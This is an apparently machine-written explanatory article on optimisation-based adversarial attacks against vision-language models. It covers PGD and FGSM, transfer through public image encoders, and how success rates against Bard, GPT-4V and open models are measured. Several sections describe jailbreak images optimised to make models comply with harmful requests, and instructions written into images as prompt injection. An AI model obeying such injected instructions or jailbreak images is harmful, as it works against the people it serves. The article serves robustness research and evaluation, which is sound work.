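# Reusing optimisation-based adversarial attacks on newer multimodal models

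## How an attack algorithm produces adversarial inputs, and how multimodal models read images

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model err. In an image, the change is often only a few brightness levels per pixel, too small for a person to notice, but it makes the model give the image a wrong label or describe a different scene. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Multimodal models, which take images and text together as input and usually answer in free text, have the same weakness. An optimisation-based attack finds the change by adjusting the input a little at a time to push the model towards a mistake.

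The search procedure is the attack algorithm, and its output, such as a particular altered photograph, is an adversarial input. When a new model comes out, an attacker can carry over an old adversarial input by showing it to the new model unchanged, or re-run the algorithm on the new model to make new inputs. The results often differ widely. A model may answer correctly on every stored image from an earlier attack and still fail on images that the same algorithm makes for it, so a tester who tries only the stored images learns little about the algorithm. When an adversarial input succeeds on a model it was not optimised against, this is usually called transfer.

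### The optimisation loop

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. An attack uses the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. It runs in a loop, and each pass has four steps.

1. Run the model on the current picture and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is one number for each pixel value: the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value went up slightly.
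3. Take a signed step. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient, and move every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the picture back into the perturbation budget. The budget, written ε, is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted one.

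Step 3 keeps only the sign of the gradient and discards its size, which suits a budget that limits the largest single change. Such a budget doesn't limit how many pixel values change, so even a value with a weak gradient may as well move the full distance. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives this reason for using the sign, and adds that the attacker must also clip the result to the range from 0 to 255 so that it remains a valid image.

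Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It goes round the loop once and spends the whole budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, θ stands for the model's weights, y is the right answer and L is the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

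xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection of step 4. They start the search from a random point inside the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. They argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

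The linear case also shows what happens when the model changes. Suppose a model has three inputs, weights (0.5, −1, 2) and a budget of 0.1 per input. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so the algorithm follows their signs and produces the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This raises the score by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35, the most this budget allows.

Now suppose a newer model has weights (0.4, 0.8, 1.5). The old perturbation moves its score by 0.04 − 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.11, because the second weight has changed sign and the change to the second input now lowers the score. Re-running the algorithm on the newer model produces the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which moves the score by 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.27. The newer model is just under a quarter less sensitive than the old one, but someone who tested it only with the old perturbation would conclude that its sensitivity had fallen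 by more than two thirds.

Mądry and colleagues measured the same gap on a real network. They trained a classifier for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) on adversarial inputs to make it more resistant to attack. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Seven steps of PGD run directly on the network, with a budget of 8, reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they used the same algorithm and budget to make adversarial inputs on an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy fell only to 64.2%. Inputs made on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. A tester who had only this last set would conclude that PGD lowers the network's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, although running PGD directly on the network lowers it by 37.3.

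Re-running an attack on the new model does not always cause more errors than reusing old inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to withstand FGSM, and it erred on 17.9% of the inputs that FGSM generated using that network, but on 19.6% of those generated using its undefended predecessor. FGSM's single step is a crude search, and this network had been trained against exactly that step. The undefended network showed the usual pattern, erring on 89.4% of inputs generated using a network of its own kind and on 40.9% of those generated using the hardened one.

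PGD searches more thoroughly, but each run still finds only one of many possible adversarial inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same picture. The final losses were nearly identical, but the perturbations pointed in almost unrelated directions. A model therefore has many adversarial inputs that are about equally good at fooling it, and its loss doesn't show which of them would also fool another model.

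### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

So far the attacker has wanted any mistake at all. This is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong answer in advance, such as the description of a different picture, and lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the two goals as

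untargeted: maximise L(F(x + δ), right answer)

targeted: minimise L(F(x + δ), chosen answer)

with F for the model, δ for the perturbation and the same budget in both cases. The loop hardly changes, but the second goal is much harder to reach. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) gives both counts for M-Attack, a method that Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). On UniDiffuser, an open model, M-Attack fooled the model with 73.3% of its images and steered it to the chosen answer with 23.1%.

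A third goal, pursued with jailbreak images, is to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Jain and colleagues express this as maximising the probability that the output contains forbidden content. That probability is hard to compute directly, so attackers use a substitute. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) optimise the image so that the reply is likely to open with words of agreement, because they expect a model that has begun to agree to continue. They also drop the projection step. Their attacker submits the image along with the request and doesn't have to deceive anyone else, so the image can look like anything.

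All these formulas need a gradient, and only somebody with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can compute one exactly. With black-box access the attacker can send inputs and look at outputs, and no more. Li and colleagues divide black-box attacks into two kinds. Query-based attacks estimate the gradient from the way the answers shift over many trial inputs, which is expensive. Transfer-based attacks never question the target model during the search. They optimise on a surrogate model, an accessible model that takes the target's place, and carry the result over. (Usage varies here. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, call query-based attacks "gray-box", since each answer reveals something about the model.)

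The surrogate need not be a complete multimodal model. It is often just an image encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, or embedding. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, state the objective that recent attacks of this kind share. For a single surrogate encoder E it reads

maximise sim( E(x + δ), E(x\*) ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

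where x\* is the picture whose description the attacker wants to hear and sim measures how alike two embeddings are. In practice attackers average this over several encoders. No text appears anywhere in the formula. The attacker makes a photograph of a dog, say, resemble a photograph of a bridge in the encoder's space, and hopes that the target model will describe a bridge.

The difference between carrying over old adversarial inputs and re-running the attack is less clear when the attack relies on surrogate models. On an open model, a re-run attack optimises directly against the target. This isn't possible on a closed commercial model, so the attack has to be re-run on surrogates, perhaps newer or better chosen ones, and the new adversarial inputs still have to transfer to the target. A failed re-run on a closed model may therefore be due to a poor choice of surrogates as much as to any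 strength in the target.

Transfer across models is also easy to confuse with generality across inputs. A universal attack searches for one perturbation that works on many inputs, which Zhang and colleagues list as a separate property. Such a perturbation may cause one model to misread every photograph and have no effect on another model. To find it, the attack adds up the loss over many examples before taking each step. With multimodal models, the examples can be prompts as well as pictures. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), a targeted image optimised for a single prompt succeeded on Flamingo, an early vision-language model, in 22% of trials across a range of tasks. Optimising the image over ten prompts raised that to 62%, and adjusting the prompts as well as the image during the search raised it to 74%. Jailbreak images are often universal in this sense. Rando and colleagues optimise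 one image over a small set of requests and then test it with requests that were not used in the search.

### Two ways of taking in an image

Whether the loop runs at all on a new model depends on how pixels reach the part that writes the answer. Most open vision-language models are adapter-based. They join an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small connecting network, which converts the encoder's embeddings into the form the language model expects for words. The encoder is often CLIP, one of a family of public encoders. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, explain that CLIP was trained on 400 million image and caption pairs from the internet to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared space. They trace the adapter design to Flamingo, which attached visual inputs to a frozen language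 model, and to BLIP-2, an open alternative whose connecting module uses a set of learnt queries to extract information from the encoder's output.

Every operation along this path is continuous. A small change in a pixel makes a small change in the embedding, which makes a small change in the probability of each possible next word, so the attack can compute gradients from the words back to the pixels. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, which joins the encoder SigLIP to the language model Gemma 2. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the prompt asks whether to stop or go. The language model gives a raw score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the attack's loss is the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". At the fourth step of PGD, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" scored 11.8. By the eighth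 step, "go" had the higher score, and after twenty steps "stop" scored 5.6 and "go" scored 13.7.

Only the loss in that loop is new. A classifier for the same task might have had two labels, but here each token in the vocabulary acts as a class. The same procedure could therefore also make the model answer "eject", and a developer who had planned for a wrong "go" might not have planned for that.

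The adapter design also helps attackers who lack the weights. Jain and colleagues point out that a pretrained encoder keeps its existing weaknesses when it is attached to a language model. If several products use the same public encoder or closely related ones, an attacker can work on the encoder alone, without using the language models.

Token-fusion models instead turn the picture into discrete tokens, like those used for words, and process picture and text as one sequence. Rando and colleagues describe how Chameleon, an open model from Meta, does this. A separate network turns the picture into 1,024 vectors, and a rounding step replaces each vector with a token from a fixed list. Meta trained Chameleon on such mixed sequences from the start instead of joining two finished parts.

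When a pixel changes slightly, the rounding step nearly always produces the same token as before, so the output does not change. Occasionally it produces a different token and the output jumps. The gradient through this step is therefore zero or undefined, and step 2 returns nothing that step 3 can use. Ordinary PGD cannot run on such a model, even with full white-box access, until the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. The rounding obstructs the search for adversarial inputs, but the model may still have them.

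Some attacks on multimodal models need no loss, gradient or surrogate, because they exploit an ability the model is supposed to have. An attacker can write an instruction in the picture itself, in small or faint lettering or as part of a web page that the model has to look at, and rely on the model to read and obey it. Jain and colleagues class this as prompt injection. Any newer model that can read can still make out the words, so whether the attack works depends on whether the model treats text in an image as an instruction. Jain and colleagues also use the label for perturbations that an algorithm has optimised to have the effect of an instruction. An optimisation loop does produce these, so the difference between carrying over an existing input and re-running the algorithm applies to them in full.

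### Counting successes when the answer is free text

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as successes. Successes are easy to count with a classifier, since the label is right or wrong, and nearly as easy when the test consists of questions with known answers. Fox and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on two open models and recorded how far accuracy fell on a standard set of questions about pictures. But a targeted attack on a captioning model yields a sentence, and somebody has to decide whether that sentence describes the chosen picture before the attempt can be counted as a success.

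Shahgir and colleagues describe the usual procedure for deciding whether an attack has succeeded. The target model separately captions the adversarial image and the picture that the attacker wanted it to see. A language model then rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success. Its instructions set scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for captions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details", so an attack can count as a success even if the caption misses a good deal of the chosen picture.

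Shahgir and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judge affects the success rate. They had Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra score the same captions, with the same threshold of 0.5. For PRAFAttack, the average success rate over six open models was 72.6% with Qwen and 82.4% with GPT. The judges largely agreed about which captions were closer, with a correlation of 0.937 between their scores, but GPT's scores were 0.116 higher on average, which put many middling captions above the threshold.

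Li and colleagues proposed keyword matching as a less subjective way to count successes. Each chosen picture has three keywords, and *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) lists the three thresholds in use: at least one keyword in the model's answer, at least two, or all three. The choice of threshold affects the success rates and can change how the methods rank. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), every attack's rate falls from the loosest threshold to the strictest. The paper's own method leads in most comparisons, but not at the middle threshold on GPT-5.4, or at the loosest and middle thresholds on the open model GLM-4.6V. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) averages success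 over a range of thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.40 on a scale of image-text similarity. This makes the result less sensitive to any one threshold, though it still depends on the similarity measure.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two text jailbreaks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 sampled replies per request and kept the best, while the second got one. If a single reply succeeds with probability p, at least one of K replies succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would therefore have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

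The same paper shows how a judge's errors can create an apparent difference between two equally vulnerable models. Suppose attacks actually succeed half the time on both. On the first model's replies, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second model's replies, it recognises 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. Anyone comparing an old model with its successor faces this risk, because the two may phrase their refusals or mistakes differently. Rando and colleagues had a similar problem when one defence made their model produce gibberish, which the judges sometimes mistook for a successful jailbreak. They stopped counting replies from the defended model that had more than 15 special characters.

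An attack's success rate applies only to the perturbation budget and number of search steps used to measure it. In tests by Shahgir and colleagues, PRAFAttack with three surrogate encoders and a budget of 16 succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs after 300 steps and 66.8% after 600. Reducing the budget to 8 lowered the rate to 22.5%. They also trained a network, SPARK, that outputs a perturbation directly in a few passes. When they trained SPARK for a budget of 16 and then scaled or clipped its perturbations to fit within 8, at most 5.3% succeeded. Training it for a budget of 8 from the start raised the rate to 22.1%.

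## Classifier attacks applied to vision-language models

Researchers have reused classifier attacks on vision-language models in two ways. One team took images that had already fooled a classifier and showed them unchanged to GPT-4. Several others reran the attack algorithm on open vision-language models, which required rewriting the loss for models that output text.

### Images made for a classifier and shown to GPT-4

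Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. The classifier, which was trained on adversarial inputs, set a record for robustness on this dataset. It labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures correctly. When the team attacked it using AutoAttack with a budget of 8, its accuracy fell to 73.71%. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD.

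Three members of the team and GPT-4's vision model then labelled those 2,629 altered images. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 (44.12%) correctly. Counting all of the other 1,469 as successful transfers would be an overestimate.

GPT-4 labelled only the altered images, so there is no way to tell how many of its errors the perturbations caused. It would surely have mislabelled some of the originals too, especially as the set probably contains many difficult pictures. The classifier mislabels about 630 of the 10,000 test pictures without any attack, and these are presumably among the 2,629. The three people labelled both versions, and on average they scored about 25 percentage points lower on the altered images.

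Some of the altered images also no longer show what their label says. In one, AutoAttack had changed a horse so much that people did not see a horse. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, and in the rest no object was clearly visible. GPT-4 can hardly be blamed for missing a horse that people cannot see either. Even if it got all 727 wrong, though, at least 742 of its errors were on valid images, which is 39% of the 1,902 valid ones. (The rule is not independent of GPT-4, since it was one of the four raters.)

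Invalid images are a particular risk when the attacked network is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial images fool people more easily if they were made on a robust network. This is probably because such a network is unaffected by most meaningless noise, so the attack succeeds only by adding something that looks like part of another object. These 2,629 images may therefore fool GPT-4 more often than images made on an ordinary classifier.

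The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a preliminary trial on some of the images, the team told GPT-4 that an attacker might have altered them and how that could change an object's appearance. Its performance improved by about 5%. They kept the plainer prompt for the main test because the human raters had not received those details. Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model takes a prompt, so the same stored image can fool it when asked one question but not another.

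If GPT-4 had labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly, it would have scored 85.31% on the full set, well above the classifier's 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues warn against reading this as greater robustness. AutoAttack had optimised the images to fool the classifier, and no comparable attack had been run against GPT-4.

### A loss for sentences

In mid-2023, two groups with white-box access to open vision-language models used PGD to make them write text that their training was meant to prevent. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) described their attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, and Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) described theirs in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Both groups attacked MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two early adapter-based models. Carlini's group also attacked LLaMA Adapter, and Qi's group also attacked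 InstructBLIP.

For a classifier, the loss of a targeted attack is a single term, −log p(y | x), where y is the chosen wrong label. A reply consists of many tokens, and a language model gives each one a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The loss therefore becomes a sum:

L(x) = − Σₜ log p( yₜ | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

Here x is the image, q is the text prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the reply the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues compute each term as if the model had already produced all the earlier tokens correctly, a technique called teacher forcing. One pass through the model then scores the whole reply. If the model instead generated the reply token by token, each token would need its own pass, and the attacker would have to backpropagate through every pass.

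Suppose the chosen reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The probability of the whole reply is 0.04 and the loss is 3.22. The second token accounts for 2.30 of that loss, so the search at first mainly raises that token's probability.

Untargeted attacks are harder to apply to models that generate sentences than to classifiers. If an attack keeps lowering the probability of a classifier's correct label, some wrong label must eventually overtake it. But lowering the probability of "a red bus" may only make a vision-language model say "the bus is red", which is still correct even though the loss has gone up. A targeted attack avoids this problem because the attacker can choose one wording and raise its probability.

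### What the first attacks found

Carlini and colleagues started each search from an image of random noise and set no effective limit on how much the attack could change it. The attack produced the chosen toxic text in every trial on every model. They compared the models by measuring the straight-line distance, over all pixel values, between the starting noise and the finished image. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA, between 2.5 and 2.7 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although their averages are only about three to four and a half times LLaVA's. The ranking is still notable because all three models follow much the same design.

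The same group had much less success with text. Two existing text attacks, each allowed to change 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model inside both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built a set of test problems on an older model, GPT-2, using brute force to make sure that each had a solution. The better attack solved 11.1% of them. Failing to find an adversarial input is therefore poor evidence that none exists, for images as well as text.

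Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would work with many requests. They optimised an image on the summed loss over 66 derogatory sentences, so that it made all of them more probable, and then paired it with 40 harmful instructions not used in the optimisation. With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 complied with 50.1% of the instructions about violence and crime. An adversarial image with a budget of 16 raised this to 80.0%, although none of the 66 sentences was about committing crimes. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen language model to a task by optimising its input on a few examples, except that here the task is to behave like a model without safety training.

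They also ran a text attack with the same loss and the same 66 sentences. It took about twelve times as much computation and ended with a higher loss than even the most tightly limited image attack. The image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, and they estimate that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images but only about 10¹²⁸ possible texts of that length. An image can also change gradually, so the search can follow a gradient throughout. They add that no theorem guarantees the image attack's advantage and that better text searches might narrow it.

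These results are for models the groups attacked directly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that jailbreak images mostly did not work on other models.

### The traffic light again

In January 2026, NVIDIA published a demonstration of a simpler attack than either of these, in which an altered picture of a red traffic light made PaliGemma 2 answer "go". It uses the same optimisation loop as attacks on classifiers and changes only the loss. Because the answer is a single token, the loss is the difference between the scores for "stop" and "go", with no need to sum over the tokens of a sentence.

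The same difference also gives the ratio of the two probabilities. At the fourth step, "stop" was about 3.7 times as likely as "go", but after twenty steps, "go" was roughly 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

The demonstration assumes that the attacker has the complete model while preparing the image and knows the prompt, which never changes. Both assumptions help the attacker, because the gradient depends on the model's weights and on the question. The search made "go" a more likely reply than "stop" to one question, but the loss doesn't control how the model would answer a different one, such as what colour the light was. An attacker who doesn't know the question would have to optimise over many possible ones.

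NVIDIA also tried changing only part of the image, as an attacker might by putting a sticker on a sign or buying a banner advertisement on a page that an AI agent will read. The resulting patches were so sensitive to position, lighting and camera noise that they would probably fail as real stickers. The suggested remedy is to move, rotate and brighten the patch at random during the search so that it has to work under all those conditions, a technique that also comes from work on classifiers. NVIDIA adds that a patch need not be subtle if only a machine will process it, and that attackers are more likely to succeed when they accept fewer limits.

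### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision under the same attack

In December 2025, Fox and colleagues used untargeted PGD to compare LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, with Meta's newer Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA-1.5 connects a CLIP encoder to a 13-billion-parameter language model through a simple projection. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder, an 8-billion-parameter language model and an adapter that feeds visual information into the language model at several depths. Meta trained it on about 6 billion image-text pairs, whereas LLaVA's first training stage used 595,000.

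Each test used 500 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard question-answering dataset. Fox and colleagues had white-box access to both models and left the questions unchanged. They tried six budgets, from 2 to 255, with 5 to 30 steps of PGD. The table gives the accuracy at each budget and the drop as a share of the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Share lost | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy | Share lost |
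|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2 | 80.4% | 8.0% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 7.8% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 9.6% | 33.0% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 22.9% | 37.4% | 12.6% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 41.2% | 31.4% | 24.5% |

(An interruption forced a new run for Llama at a budget of 255, on a fresh sample where its accuracy without an attack was 41.6%. The last share is relative to that figure.)

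Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by up to 36.0. That conclusion depends on the two largest perturbation budgets, at which the changes to the image are obvious. At budgets of 4 and 8, Llama lost more points than LLaVA, and it lost a larger share of its starting accuracy at every budget up to 16. Llama also started at only 42.8% accuracy, so it had fewer correct answers to lose, which makes its smaller drop in points weak evidence of robustness.

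Llama's starting accuracy was below the 75.2% that Meta reported for the model on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format or the way they prepared the images. This is a problem for the comparison, because only the other model was working normally.

The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one. Taken literally, that rule accepts "unknown" when the right answer is "no", because "unknown" contains the letters "no". The scoring could therefore miss part of the effect of an attack that made a model's replies vague.

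A larger doubt is whether the attack searched thoroughly enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide, recommends checking that a larger budget always makes the attack more successful and that a very large one pushes accuracy down to the level of guessing. Llama's results fail the first check. Its accuracy rose from 32.4% at a budget of 4 to 37.4% at a budget of 128, even though every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger. Sampling error of three or four points may explain some of this, but a thorough search should have produced a clear fall in accuracy. LLaVA's results may fail the second check. At a budget of 255 the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, even a blank square, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since many questions about photographs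 have a likely answer, but the test had no blank-image baseline to show how many.

Failing these checks has exposed a faulty evaluation before. The original evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a budget twice the full range of pixel values. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) explained that such a result means the attack is being applied incorrectly, and described a better attack that reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

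Other tests of LLaVA also suggest that this PGD run was weak. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes a smaller LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary CLIP encoder as "completely vulnerable" to untargeted attacks at budgets of 2 and 4. Even versions with hardened encoders scored lower than the 80.6% of Fox and colleagues' undefended LLaVA. At a budget of 4 on VQAv2, the hardened model in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) kept an accuracy of 49.28%, and the one in *Double Visual Defense* (2025) fell from 74.8% to 59.6%. Differences in model size and scoring may account for part of the gap, but an ordinary encoder is unlikely to withstand PGD better than encoders trained against it.

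Fox and colleagues conclude more broadly from their comparison that robustness does not necessarily increase with ordinary accuracy. Two models could not establish this even with a strong attack and a sound baseline, and these two also differ in encoder, adapter, language model and training data. Studies that change only the encoder provide better evidence. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), LLaVA and another open model, OpenFlamingo, performed best on unaltered pictures with the original CLIP, but it left them with no robustness at budgets of 2 and 4. With hardened encoders, they lost some ordinary accuracy but withstood the attacks much better.

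The claim is therefore right, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to attack. *Robust CLIP* also compared two ways of hardening the encoder, FARE and TeCoA. LLaVA was more accurate with FARE than with TeCoA on unaltered pictures in every dataset, and under attack in most of them.

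## Attacks built on public image encoders, from Bard to GPT-4.5

PGD needs a model's weights, which companies don't publish for closed commercial models. Since 2023, researchers have worked around this by optimising a picture on public image encoders until its embedding resembles that of a quite different picture, then submitting it to the closed model. The attack succeeds if the closed model's encoder also gives the two pictures similar embeddings. The attacker can't check this in advance and has to assume that encoders trained on similar data for similar purposes share weaknesses.

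### The objective

With m public encoders E₁, …, Eₘ as surrogate models, the objective for a single encoder becomes an average:

maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( Eⱼ(x + δ), Eⱼ(x\*) ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here x is again the photograph of a dog, x\* the photograph of a bridge and δ the perturbation. The function cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends only on direction, which suits CLIP because CLIP's training also compares embeddings by direction alone.

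Each encoder contributes one similarity score, and the attacker averages the scores. The formula never compares embeddings from different encoders. Such a comparison would be meaningless because each encoder has its own embedding space, often with a different number of dimensions.

The budget ε rules out the trivial solution of turning the dog image into an ordinary photograph of a bridge, which a model would be right to describe as a bridge. The rest of the attack is the same PGD loop as before.

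### AttackVLM: matching a sentence or matching a picture

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach, under the name AttackVLM, on open models treated as black boxes, with a budget of 8. Attackers start with a sentence they want the model to produce. Because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, they can match the picture directly to that sentence. They can also use a text-to-image generator to turn the sentence into a target picture, then match the original picture to the target.

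On the surrogate models, matching adversarial images to the chosen sentence looked far better than matching them to a picture generated from it. On one CLIP encoder, images matched to the sentence had an average similarity to it of 0.570, compared with 0.302 for those matched to the generated picture. Unrelated photographs averaged 0.142, and the generated pictures averaged 0.313.

The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues showed the images to other models. The table gives the similarity between each model's answer and the chosen sentence, averaged over five text encoders. The first column, for the unaltered photographs, is the baseline because those photographs are unrelated to the sentence.

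| Target model | Unaltered photograph | Matched to sentence | Matched to picture | Matched to picture, then refined with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

(The table omits BLIP and BLIP-2, for which the paper prints identical sentence-matching results in every column, probably a copying error. Picture matching raised their scores from about 0.45 to 0.755 and 0.543.)

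Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, and the surrogate scores support this explanation. When an adversarial image matches a sentence almost twice as well as a real picture of the scene does, resemblance to the scene can't explain its score. The search has presumably found pixel combinations that trigger too strong a response in that particular encoder, and there is no reason to expect the same response in another encoder. Picture matching, by contrast, stopped at about the score of a real picture.

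The table also shows that transfer alone achieved little on some models. It raised LLaVA's score by 0.012, so Zhao and colleagues' description of its success rate as high fits UniDiffuser but not LLaVA. The large gain on LLaVA came from queries, and each gradient estimate required a hundred of them.

They also magnified the perturbations tenfold but saw no trace of the target, and a captioning model didn't describe it either. They took this as a sign that the models are inherently vulnerable. Two years later, another group treated the lack of visible traces as a fault in the attack.

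### Google's Bard and three other chatbots

The first commercial chatbot to get a thorough test of this kind was Bard, Google's predecessor to Gemini. In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered 100 photographs with a budget of 16. Their surrogates were three encoders: CLIP, the encoder from BLIP-2, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Their main attack had no target picture. It pushed each image's embedding away from where it started:

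maximise Σⱼ ‖ Eⱼ(x + δ) − Eⱼ(x) ‖²

This attack is untargeted, but it counted as a success only if Bard got the main object wrong, not just the colour, number or background. Bard misdescribed 22 of the 100 images, including a stone castle that it described as two men, and refused to describe another five. On the unaltered photographs, it made no such mistakes and refused one.

Dong and colleagues also tried using complete open models as surrogates, raising the probability of a chosen sentence with the summed loss that white-box attacks use. This fooled Bard only 10% of the time. They suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, particularly because commercial language models are usually much larger than open ones. The two attacks differed in their goals as well as their surrogates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogates. But the result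 is consistent with AttackVLM's, where bringing text into the search also made transfer worse.

Leaving text out of the search also helps the attacker because the images are not fitted to any particular prompt wording. The images that fooled Bard when the prompt was "Describe this image" also fooled it when the request for a description was worded differently.

Dong and colleagues then tested the same 100 images on other chatbots. Baidu's ERNIE Bot misdescribed 86% of them, GPT-4V 45% and Microsoft's Bing Chat 26%. GPT-4V became available only after the first version of the paper, so this was a test of stored images on a newly released product, and they worked twice as often there as on Bard. The search for these images had not used Bard, so they were no more fitted to Bard than to GPT-4V. In the earlier comparisons of stored and fresh inputs, which suggested that success would drop on a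 newer model, the stored inputs had been optimised on the older model.

Refusals make the ranking of the chatbots less certain. Bing Chat rejected 30 of the 100 images because it detected noise in them. It misdescribed 26 of the 70 it answered, or 37%, which is closer to GPT-4V's rate than the 26% for all 100 images. Bard misdescribed 23% of the images it answered. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher rate partly to its tendency to give vague descriptions of altered images where Bing Chat refused.

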